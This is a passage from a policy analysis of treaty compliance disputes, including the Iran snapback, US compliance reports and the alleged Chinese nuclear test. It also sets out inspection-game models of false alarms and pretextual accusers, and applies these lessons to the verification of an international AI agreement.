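They argued first that the E3 had broken the deal themselves, by failing to make up for the damage that American sanctions did to Iran's trade. The E3 replied in their notice that they had consistently upheld their commitments. That claim needs qualification, because in October 2023 the E3 and the European Union kept some sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift, saying that Iran's own breaches justified this. Still, unlike the United States, the E3 had stayed in the deal and continued to attend its meetings.

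The second objection was that the E3 had never finished the dispute steps. They had referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. According to Iran Watch, the participants extended the discussion indefinitely on 4 February. Meetings continued, including a ministerial meeting that December, and talks in 2021 and 2022 failed to bring Iran and the United States back into compliance. The E3's notice describes all this but does not mention an Advisory Board. In a letter that the IAEA published, Iran also objected that the E3's history of the procedure started too late and left out Iran's own earlier complaints.

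The E3's argument is slightly stronger here. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures before notifying the Council. If an indefinite extension meant that the steps could end only when everyone agreed, Iran could have kept the complaint open until the resolution expired. But the E3 had more than five years to request an Advisory Board opinion, which would have taken 15 days. An independent opinion in their favour would have made it harder to claim that they had rushed to punishment. Iran could also have requested one, but it had its own reasons to avoid an opinion on a uranium stockpile 28 times the limit.

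Iran's third argument was that its breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. In a statement issued by Iran's UN mission, the Foreign Ministry stressed that Iran had designed its steps to be reversible. This was a reasonable defence of the early steps in 2019. It is less convincing for the later steps, because enriching uranium to 60% gave Iran technical knowledge that it could not give back, and restricting inspectors created gaps in the record that later access might never fill. Inspectors can measure how much uranium Iran has enriched, but they have no special expertise in judging whether another government's breach excuses the enrichment.

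### The September votes

The E3 used the 30 days to bargain, offering to extend the resolution's expiry date if Iran restored cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stock and resumed serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia and China saw the agreement as serious progress, but the E3 wanted Iran to carry it out.

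South Korea, the Council's president that month, put the draft to continue sanctions relief to a vote on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea). Before the vote, the British representative said the process required only a notice from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. On this view, the Council could not dismiss the complaint for lack of evidence and could only vote to continue the relief.

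A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same count, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining. France complained that Iran would not disclose the location of 450 kg of enriched uranium. Sierra Leone, which had welcomed the Cairo agreement, said the proposal lacked concrete steps with dates. Its vote against the extension is some evidence that the E3 had persuaded governments beyond their usual allies.

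Each draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so both would have failed even if no country had a veto. The default decided the outcome, because the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to stop them. If the E3 had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, the same nine countries might have voted for it, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. The old sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

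### A year of arguing about whether it happened

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." On 18 October, the original expiry date of Resolution 2231, China, Iran and Russia declared in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) that the resolution had ended and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The E3 replied in a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2025) that they had followed the procedure exactly, and noted that the lists of sanctioned people and companies were back online.

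If the E3 are correct, every UN member must enforce the sanctions, but if Russia and China are correct, there are none to enforce. Each position has consequences for shipping companies and banks. Neither side has to submit to a court, and each has allies that trade according to its position.

On 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding Iran in noncompliance, the IAEA's Board voted to refer it to the Security Council, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Kossaify (2026) in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* calls this the first such referral in 20 years. But the Council committee that should have supervised the sanctions was not functioning.

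The United States then tried to renew the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions before it expired on 26 September. Renewal needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China vetoed on 17 September. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Russia and China revived their argument that the sanctions had ended under the nuclear deal, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The underlying disagreement was still unresolved in early December.

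Russia had ended the joint mechanism on Syria in much the same way. Resolution 2231 protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the work of enforcing them. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would need a monitoring body whose mandate and budget also continue by default.

### Comparing the two attempts

| | United States, 2020 | E3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Left the deal in 2018 but was still on the resolution's list of participants | Remained in the deal; opponents said their breaches cost them the right to complain |
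| Evidence | IAEA figures showing clear breaches | IAEA figures showing far larger breaches, plus lost inspection records |
| Earlier dispute steps | Relied on the E3's referral | Made the referral and held years of talks, but used no Advisory Board |
| Own compliance | Had restored its sanctions | Kept some sanctions past their agreed end date |
| Council's response | Thirteen members objected; no vote | Nine members voted against continuing relief and four for it |
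| Outcome | Few governments recognised the sanctions, and the US later withdrew its claim | The UN relisted its sanctions; Iran, Russia and China reject them |

The United States in 2020 and the E3 in 2025 both had accurate evidence from independent inspectors, so a rule requiring technical proof before a complaint would have stopped neither of them. The American attempt failed mostly because of the United States' standing and conduct, as other governments did not want to reward a state for breaking the deal first. Iran's breaches were larger by 2025, which helped the E3, but I doubt that better evidence alone would have made the American attempt succeed.

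### What a trigger without a veto prevents and invites

The reversed veto prevents a powerful ally from protecting a violator. Syria had such protection for years. The countries most likely to break a compute threshold in an AI agreement include permanent members of the Security Council, which could veto any punishment that required an ordinary Council vote.

A reversed veto would be useful if an AI agreement gave a country something that others could take back. For example, a state might get access to advanced chips in return for accepting a cap on training runs, with export controls returning automatically after a serious breach. The threat would be credible because the accuser would not need permission to carry it out. It would be much less effective against the United States, which designs most of the chips. The agreement would need to give each side something valuable to lose, which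 the Iran deal's drafters did not do.

The danger is that one government's belief that a breach is serious becomes enough to impose a punishment. An accuser with a veto did not need other governments to agree, and it could demand concessions in return for withdrawing its notice. The E3's bargaining looks legitimate because their conditions were mostly about inspections and diplomacy. In an AI agreement with the same procedure, a government that wanted to see a rival's model weights could use the 30 days to ask for them.

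Such a trigger also tends to lose its value once someone uses it. The threat may have helped to produce the Cairo agreement, but Iran abandoned that agreement in November 2025, after the sanctions had returned. The expiry date added pressure, because the E3 gave notice only seven weeks before they would have lost the power, and a notice after mid-September would have left too little time to complete the 30-day period. An AI agreement could avoid this deadline by pausing the expiry of its penalties while a complaint is pending.

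A sensible change would be to keep the automatic penalty but have an independent technical panel, rather than the accuser, decide whether the evidence shows a serious breach. If the panel found one, the penalty would take effect unless the parties voted to prevent it. The panel could also certify when the earlier dispute steps were over, which would remove one of the main arguments of 2025. It would need a short deadline so that the accused could not delay the penalty by delaying the panel.

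It is harder to write a rule about the accuser's own compliance. If any breach removed the right to complain, a violator could search its accuser's records for a late declaration and use it to block the complaint. Two states that had both cheated would have no way to report each other. A narrower rule would suspend the right to trigger automatic penalties only for a state that had formally left the agreement or that the panel had found in serious breach. That state could still give the panel evidence, and another party could act on it. This rule would have barred the United States from triggering snapback in 2020. It would have barred the E3 in 2025 only if a panel had found that keeping sanctions past their end date was a serious breach, and no independent body ever ruled on that.

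## United States compliance reports: one government as accuser and judge

In both snapback disputes, the accusers could cite measurements by IAEA inspectors. Many agreements have no inspectors, or none with a right to enter the suspected site, so the most detailed public charges often come from one government. Each year the US State Department reports on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control promises. American officials collect the evidence, interpret the treaty and announce the result. Internationally, their findings of "non-compliance" are only accusations.

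### Who writes the report

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president must send the report to Congress by 15 April. The Secretary of State prepares it and must consult the defence and energy secretaries and the country's most senior military officer. The Secretary also needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. An official who wanted to exaggerate a charge would therefore have to get it past the director, although all these people work for the same president.

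The law also makes it hard to drop a charge quietly. Once an issue has appeared in a report, every later annual report must include it until somebody resolves it and Congress learns how. If the president misses the April deadline, the intelligence director must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. The drawback of repeating issues is that a suspicion can linger for years. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State acknowledges that the evidence does not show a nuclear violation by Burma in 2024, but it repeats a concern about past work and refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details.

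Congress gets classified annexes as well as the public text. Some findings may appear only in the annexes, so a country not accused in the public text cannot assume that the United States has cleared it.

The State Department also assesses its own government's compliance, and it concluded that the United States met all its obligations in 2024. That year, the United States withheld data that the New START nuclear treaty required it to give Russia and refused to facilitate Russian inspections. The State Department considered these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. It may be right, but Iran made a similar argument about its uranium, and no independent body ruled on either argument.

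### What the wording means

The report uses different words for binding treaties and political promises, and it separates settled conclusions from doubts. The examples come from the 2025 edition.

| Type of promise | US officials have concluded that the state broke it | Doubt remains about the facts or the law |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Violation: Iran, for failing to answer inspectors' questions about undeclared nuclear material | Compliance concern: China, over military research on toxins |
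| Political commitment | Non-adherence: North Korea, over its continuing nuclear activities | Adherence concern: China and Russia, over their promises not to test nuclear weapons |

The distinction is useful, but "concern" can mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. It also does not show whether officials are unsure what happened or unsure whether the treaty forbids it. The 2025 edition is more precise about Iran, which it judges to be violating its inspection duties but not building a bomb.

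Critics with very different politics have complained about the public text. In *Annual Compliance Report*, Spring and Dodge (2012) of the conservative Heritage Foundation called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists objected in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the State Department was blaming others while offering little evidence. Ambiguity and a lack of public evidence are hard to avoid when officials publish a conclusion but keep most of the intelligence behind it secret.

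### From private questions to public charges

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a private channel for raising their suspicions. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries met regularly in Geneva. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

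The commission worked fairly well in the 1970s. The Americans asked whether the Soviets were testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the treaty forbade, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans changed the shelters. Both disputes ended without either government having to admit a violation. But the commission had no neutral member to break a deadlock, and its secrecy led some Americans to suspect that diplomats were covering up Soviet cheating.

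In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a public report accusing the Soviet Union of breaking several agreements. The report stated some violations outright, but said the Soviets had "almost certainly" broken the ABM Treaty with a new radar and had "likely" tested nuclear weapons above a limit of 150 kilotons. In 1985 Congress required annual reports on Soviet compliance, and in the 1990s it replaced them with the present report on all countries.

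In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment contradicted the testing charge, concluding that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. American analysts had learned to estimate the size of explosions at their own site in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site does. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same size. The analysts could have made a false charge sincerely, much as a wrong guess about utilisation could make a legal training run look like a violation.

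### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The United States was correct when it accused the Soviet Union of building a radar that violated the ABM Treaty. In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct missile defences. This one was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

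The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. The Americans pointed out that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and faced the wrong way for tracking most satellites. It also filled a gap in Soviet coverage against missiles from submarines in the Pacific.

In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress and their advisers visit the unfinished site. The visitors doubted that the radar was suitable for directing missile defences. Their assessment made it look less dangerous but could not settle the legal question, which depended on whether the radar was for early warning. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar, which the government had already agreed to dismantle, violated the treaty. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the inland site largely because building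 in the far north would have cost much more.

The charge was politically useful to Reagan's administration, since many of its officials wanted to escape the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. But other governments could assess it for themselves, because the main evidence was a building too large to hide or move, and whether it broke the treaty depended partly on its location. Knowing where a data centre is would not help them judge in the same way whether a training run broke an AI agreement.

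Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was harder for outsiders to judge. In July 2014 the State Department found that Russia had violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American officials did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia insisted that its range was under 500 km. In November 2018 the United States said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one, apparently to hide that the missile could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

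NATO's members endorsed the charge the next month, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation from its own sources. Its confirmation was better corroboration than endorsements from a dozen allies relying on an American briefing. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at it and that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

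### The charge that China tested in secret

The American charge against China grew much more specific over seven years. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). This did not quite accuse China of a violation, because some experiments with nuclear material are legal. The United States interprets the test ban treaty, which China has signed, as forbidding any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

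The 2020 report expressed concern about whether China was meeting this "zero-yield" standard. It cited work at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and China's "lack of transparency on its nuclear testing activities" (quoted in Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that the report accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations and referred authorised readers to classified material. The CTBTO said at the time that the data had been flowing without interruption since August 2019.

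The 2020 report mainly covered 2019, so its concern was not about the event of 22 June 2020 that the United States now calls a test. The public edition of April 2025 repeated the general concern but still identified no new problem with Chinese testing.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, and said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in an underground cavity. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its test-ban obligations.

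Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw attributed the signal to a single explosion and declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

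### What the sensors recorded

According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that the monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date and that later analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, according to the CTBTO's statement (2026). The CTBTO could not determine their cause from this data alone.

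The two statements are compatible. The network recorded some shaking, but the shaking was too weak to identify as a nuclear test.

Independent seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, could not confirm or refute the charge either. They found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the ground, were strong compared with its sideways shear waves. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when the signal is weak and only one station records it well.

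Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data with a more sensitive method that compares faint signals with those of known past events. He found 12 candidate events in the wider region that day. Most of the 30 he found over three days came during working hours, which suggests mining or other industry. A computer identified them and no analyst had reviewed them, so they mainly show how many small tremors the official bulletin misses. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive for or against the charge.

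The German research institute SWP takes the accusation more seriously. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites an American estimate that the signal matched an explosion of 10 tons. Decoupling in rock might reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been:

10 tons × 20 = 200 tons, up to 10 tons × 40 = 400 tons

SWP argues that such a large yield points to a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments are much weaker. But SWP assumes much of what it needs to prove. The yield is that large only if somebody hid an explosion in a cavity, and the seismic data have not established that there was an explosion. Without a cavity, the estimate stays at 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce.

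SWP also suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's approximate coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart, much too far for both to have come from one cavity. Location estimates for such weak events can be badly wrong, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but it is a reason not to treat the double signal as strong evidence.

DiNanno gave China an easy reply by mentioning, immediately before accusing it, President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. However, the American wish to test is not evidence that China didn't test. China could also have done more to answer the charge. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the American test site in Nevada, and both countries declined.

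According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), nobody had independently confirmed the charge by October 2026. The paper recommends voluntary measures at the test sites until the treaty takes effect. Meanwhile, the two governments had returned to something like the old commission. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks, and Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's sites. Visits could make future activity easier to interpret but might reveal little about a tremor from 2020.

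### How the public responds to charges and denials

A public accusation can also put pressure on a government through its own citizens. In *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), the political scientists Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt used survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their opinions. They argue that a government accused of breaking international law can limit the damage at home by contesting the charge. If so, a government has reason to deny a charge whether or not the denial is true, and other governments should give the denial little weight unless it comes with records or access.

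The accuser's identity may also affect how the public in the accused country responds. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found in *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019) that foreign criticism of China's human rights record could make Chinese respondents more defensive when it came from the United States. The study concerned human rights rather than arms control, and people who read a short text in a survey may react differently during a real crisis. Still, even a correct American charge about a Chinese training run could plausibly strengthen the Chinese government at home. The same charge from a neutral panel would be harder to present as an attack by a rival.

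### Why national reports are still useful

A government can act without waiting for a council to vote. The United States publicly announced its charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar some six months after discovering the radar. But national reports can also be slow, and the specific charge against China came more than five years after the event.

Governments also have satellites, intercepts and informants that an international body cannot match. A national report lets a government disclose its conclusion while keeping the details secret, but other countries must then decide how much to trust that conclusion.

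The best argument for these reports is that international procedures are often unavailable. A veto can end an investigation, as it did in Syria, and inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur under a treaty that is not in force. If states could accuse only through official bodies, a violator could escape scrutiny by blocking those bodies.

An AI agreement could keep national reports and make them harder to abuse. The parties could require an accuser to raise its concern in a confidential commission first, with a fixed deadline so that the accused could not stall. The accuser could then publish, but it would have to rate its confidence in the facts separately from its confidence in its interpretation of the agreement. It would also have to give a technical panel whatever evidence it could safely share. No such procedure existed when American officials accused Moonshot. Outside experts should also review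 the accuser's own compliance, because a government reviewing itself will rarely report a violation.

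## Game models of false alarms and accusers' incentives

When an American official accuses China of a secret nuclear test, other governments have to guess how reliable the evidence is and what the accuser stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can express both guesses as numbers. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI agreements, so most of the examples use invented ones, but the examples can still show that some plausible rules would not work.

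### Why inspectors and violators both randomise

An inspection game has two players, an inspector who cannot check everything and an inspected party who might gain by cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money. If the inspectors then stopped, passengers would stop paying and checks would become worthwhile again. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides do best by being unpredictable.

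Ticket inspectors should check just often enough that a passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that means checking 3/60 of passengers, or 5%. Passengers dodge just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. If each check costs €1, they dodge on one trip in 60. Doubling the fine would halve the checks needed.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) applied this kind of reasoning to problems such as choosing which tremors to inspect under a nuclear test ban. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of time periods, and the inspected state can count how many remain. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and a violator would lose as much if caught as it would gain by escaping. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first month, the state is free to cheat in the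 second. The formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) implies that the inspector should inspect in the first month only one time in three. With three inspections over 12 months, the chance of an inspection in the first month should be about 22%, slightly below the 25% that an even spread would give.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler found that the inspector does better by announcing these odds in advance and sticking to them, while keeping the inspection dates secret. As von Stengel explains, the state then obeys as long as any inspections remain, whereas in Dresher's game it sometimes cheats. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, think this approach suits inspectors well because they can credibly announce a strategy, while a state that plans to cheat cannot. However, a council that votes on each inspection separately, as under the test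 ban treaty, cannot promise fixed odds.

Avenhaus also calculates how likely detection must be. If there are no false alarms, a state complies when the chance of detection is greater than

gain from undetected cheating ÷ (that gain + loss if caught)

A state that would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught complies only if the chance of detection is above 80%. If the loss were 4, a chance above 50% would be enough.

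### How often an alarm is right

Researchers working on nuclear non-proliferation in the 1980s added false alarms and missed violations to inspection games, according to *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019). *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats an inspection as a statistical test that the inspected party can plan around. The results of such a test are easy to misread even when the inspected party does no planning.

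Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and 2% of them, or 20, are breaking it. A monitoring system detects 80% of violations and gives a false alarm at 5% of compliant sites. On average, it flags 16 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 compliant sites. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore:

16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

An accuser who honestly reported every alarm would be wrong three times out of four, even though the system clears 95% of innocent sites. This error rate depends heavily on how common violations are. If 20% of sites were violating the agreement, the accuser would be wrong one time in five.

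A second, independent system with the same error rates helps a great deal. Both systems would flag 12.8 violators on average (20 × 0.8 × 0.8) but only 2.45 compliant sites (980 × 0.05 × 0.05):

12.8 ÷ (12.8 + 2.45) ≈ 84%

The drawback is that more violators escape. Requiring both alarms catches 64% of them instead of 80%.

The improvement shrinks quickly if the second source sometimes repeats the first, as in the circular reporting that investigators looked for in Syria. The table assumes that the second source is independent whenever it isn't copying the first.

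| How often the second source copies the first | Violators flagged by both | Compliant sites flagged by both | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 13.1 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 50% of the time | 14.4 | 25.7 | 36% |
| Always | 16 | 49 | 25% |

Copying one time in ten removes almost a third of the improvement.

The share of violators isn't fixed either, because states respond to inspections. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, perfect compliance is unstable. If every state complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would stop inspecting and some states would start cheating. Suppose the inspector gains three times as much from catching a violation as it loses from a false alarm. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, Avenhaus's formula gives a violation rate of 1 in 49, or about 2%. A quarter of alarms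 are then correct, so the gain from each violation caught offsets the losses from three false alarms.

If engineers halved the sensors' false-alarm rate, states in this model would cheat about half as often, but an alarm would still be right only a quarter of the time. This result assumes that states know how good the sensors are and adjust their behavior accordingly, which seems optimistic in the first years of an agreement.

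The inspector can do better by promising always to inspect and announcing how sensitive the test will be. Avenhaus shows that a sensitive enough test makes compliance the state's best choice, despite the extra false alarms. Because the state then complies, every alarm is false. The agreement should therefore limit the harm that false alarms do to innocent states, for example by resolving them privately. This also helps deterrence, because a state that suffers badly from false alarms has less to lose by cheating.

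### Which fines deter a pretextual accuser

These games assume that the inspector dislikes false alarms. A government that makes a pretextual accusation may welcome one, so it needs a different model. Suppose that any government, honest or not, files a charge if

pV + B − C − (1 − p)dF > 0

Here p is the chance that the charge is true, and V is what confirmation is worth to the accuser. B is the political gain from accusing, whatever investigators find. C is the cost of filing. F is the penalty that an unconfirmed charge can bring, and d is the chance that it does. For now, assume that investigators confirm every true charge.

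Suppose V is 10 and C is 1. An honest accuser has no political gain and a p of 0.3, slightly higher than a single alarm justified in the data-centre example. A pretextual accuser has no real evidence, so its p is 0.02, the same as for a randomly chosen site, but its political gain, B, is 4. Without a penalty, the honest accuser expects to gain 2 by filing (0.3 × 10 − 1) and the pretextual accuser expects to gain 3.2 (0.02 × 10 + 4 − 1).

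If the agreement fines every unconfirmed charge, d is 1. The honest accuser files only if

2 − 0.7F > 0, so F must be below about 2.9

The pretextual accuser gives up only if

3.2 − 0.98F < 0, so F must be above about 3.3

Any fine large enough to deter the pretextual accuser also deters the honest one. A higher filing cost has the same problem, because the honest accuser stops filing when the cost reaches 3, while the pretextual one continues until it reaches 4.2.

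Now suppose a review body fines only charges it considers baseless, but sometimes misjudges them. It fines 10% of the honest accuser's unconfirmed charges but only 60% of the pretextual accuser's. The honest accuser now files if the fine is below about 28.6 (2 ÷ 0.07), and the pretextual accuser doesn't file if it is above about 5.4 (3.2 ÷ 0.588). Any fine from about 5.5 to 28 therefore deters only the pretextual accuser.

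The reviewers could be much less accurate and still be useful. If they fined 60% of the pretextual accuser's unconfirmed charges, some fine would work as long as they fined fewer than about 52% of the honest accuser's. But the range of suitable fines would then be very narrow, and negotiators would have to guess the right amount almost exactly. The model supports reserving penalties for abusive requests, as the chemical and test-ban treaties both do.

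### What research on lawsuits adds

Courts also want to discourage weak claims without deterring strong ones. *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) compares two equally likely victims, one with a 30% chance of winning in court and one with an 80% chance. A trial costs each side $20,000. If winners receive $100,000 and losers pay no penalty, both victims sue. Raising the award to $174,000 and the penalty for losing to just over $46,000 deters the weaker claim but not the stronger one. The defendant's expected cost stays at about $75,000, so the defendant has the same incentive to avoid causing harm, while total trial costs fall by half.

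This works because a stronger plaintiff gains more from a larger award and has less to fear from a penalty. A larger reward would help with accusations too. If V rose from 10 to 20, even a fine on every unconfirmed charge would work, provided it was between about 3.5 and 7.1. But V depends on whether anyone acts on a confirmed violation. When a veto protects a violator, as Russia's veto protected Syria, confirmation is worth less, so a smaller fine would silence an honest accuser.

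Polinsky and Rubinfeld also consider the British rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs. In their example, the rule is too mild to stop the weaker plaintiff. This is a reason to doubt that the chemical treaty's penalty, which is at most the cost of the inspection, is strong enough.

However, a plaintiff with a valid claim can lose for lack of evidence. In product liability cases, for example, some victims have thrown away their receipts. Similarly, a country without satellites might have a true complaint about a data centre but little evidence, and a penalty on every losing accuser would harm such a country most.

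One possible solution is to make what the accuser pays depend on how badly it lost. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, argue that when plaintiffs can't predict the outcome, neither the British rule nor the American one, under which each side pays its own costs, leads them to make the best decisions about suing. They study rules under which payment also depends on the margin of victory. In an AI agreement, a panel could provide such a margin by grading its findings. An accuser might pay only if its charge received the lowest grade, and pay nothing if the evidence fell just short.

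Some unfounded accusations are careless rather than dishonest. Bone (1997), in *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, notes that most earlier models concerned plaintiffs who knew their claims were worthless. He also models plaintiffs who sue without investigating first, even though they could have. An American court rule requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, and an AI agreement could require the same of accusers. A review body would find it much easier to check whether an accuser had asked for electricity records than whether it had believed its own accusation.

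### Frightened accusers and uncertain culprits

In the models discussed so far, the accuser risks only an official penalty. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider a monitor whom the wrongdoer can punish for reporting misconduct. If investigators act only when they receive a report, the wrongdoer can tell that the monitor reported. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, concludes that investigators who respond too strongly to reports will stop receiving them.

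Investigators can protect the monitor by sometimes inspecting without a report and sometimes ignoring one. Imagine a small country that might report a great power on which it depends for trade. The great power thinks there is a 10% chance of a report. If inspectors visit 30% of the time after a report and 10% of the time without one, a visit means there is only a 25% chance that the small country reported anything:

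0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

If the inspectors doubled both rates, to 60% and 20%, the figure would still be 25%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend this approach of first getting people to report, then increasing enforcement without revealing more about whether someone reported. They also prove that investigators can put bounds on the amount of misconduct using only reports they cannot verify, even when the monitors have different reasons to lie. However, the method needs a steady programme of inspections to conceal reports, which is missing from treaties in which every visit begins with a named accuser.

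Sometimes investigators know that something happened but not who did it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a country that may face cyberattacks from several others. The country can miss an attack, raise a false alarm or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the US Defense Department initially attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

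In this model, one suspect's behaviour affects all the others. If North Korea attacks more often, the victim suspects North Korea more and everyone else less, so other attackers are less likely to be blamed. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited this in 2018 by using North Korean internet addresses to attack the Winter Olympics. Data centres are easier to trace than hackers because they stay in one place. But if inspectors found a banned training run on rented chips in a third country, they might not know who was running it. The real violator would then have a reason to accuse somebody else.

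Baliga and colleagues find that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that demanding too much certainty can weaken it. For example, a government might retaliate only when it is at least 60% sure that an alert is right. If it gets 100 alerts that are right 70% of the time, it acts on all of them and punishes 70 attackers and 30 innocent parties. If a new test then splits the alerts into 50 that are right 90% of the time and 50 that are right half the time, the government acts only on the first group and punishes 45 attackers and 5 innocent parties. Sparing 25 innocent parties may well be worth it, but attackers are less likely to be punished and so are deterred less.

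The defender can improve deterrence by committing to its responses in advance. The best policy may include a milder response when it is especially unclear who was responsible. Graded findings would make such a policy easier to write into an agreement, which could set a small fixed response to a doubtful finding and a larger one to a firm finding.

### Where the models fail between states

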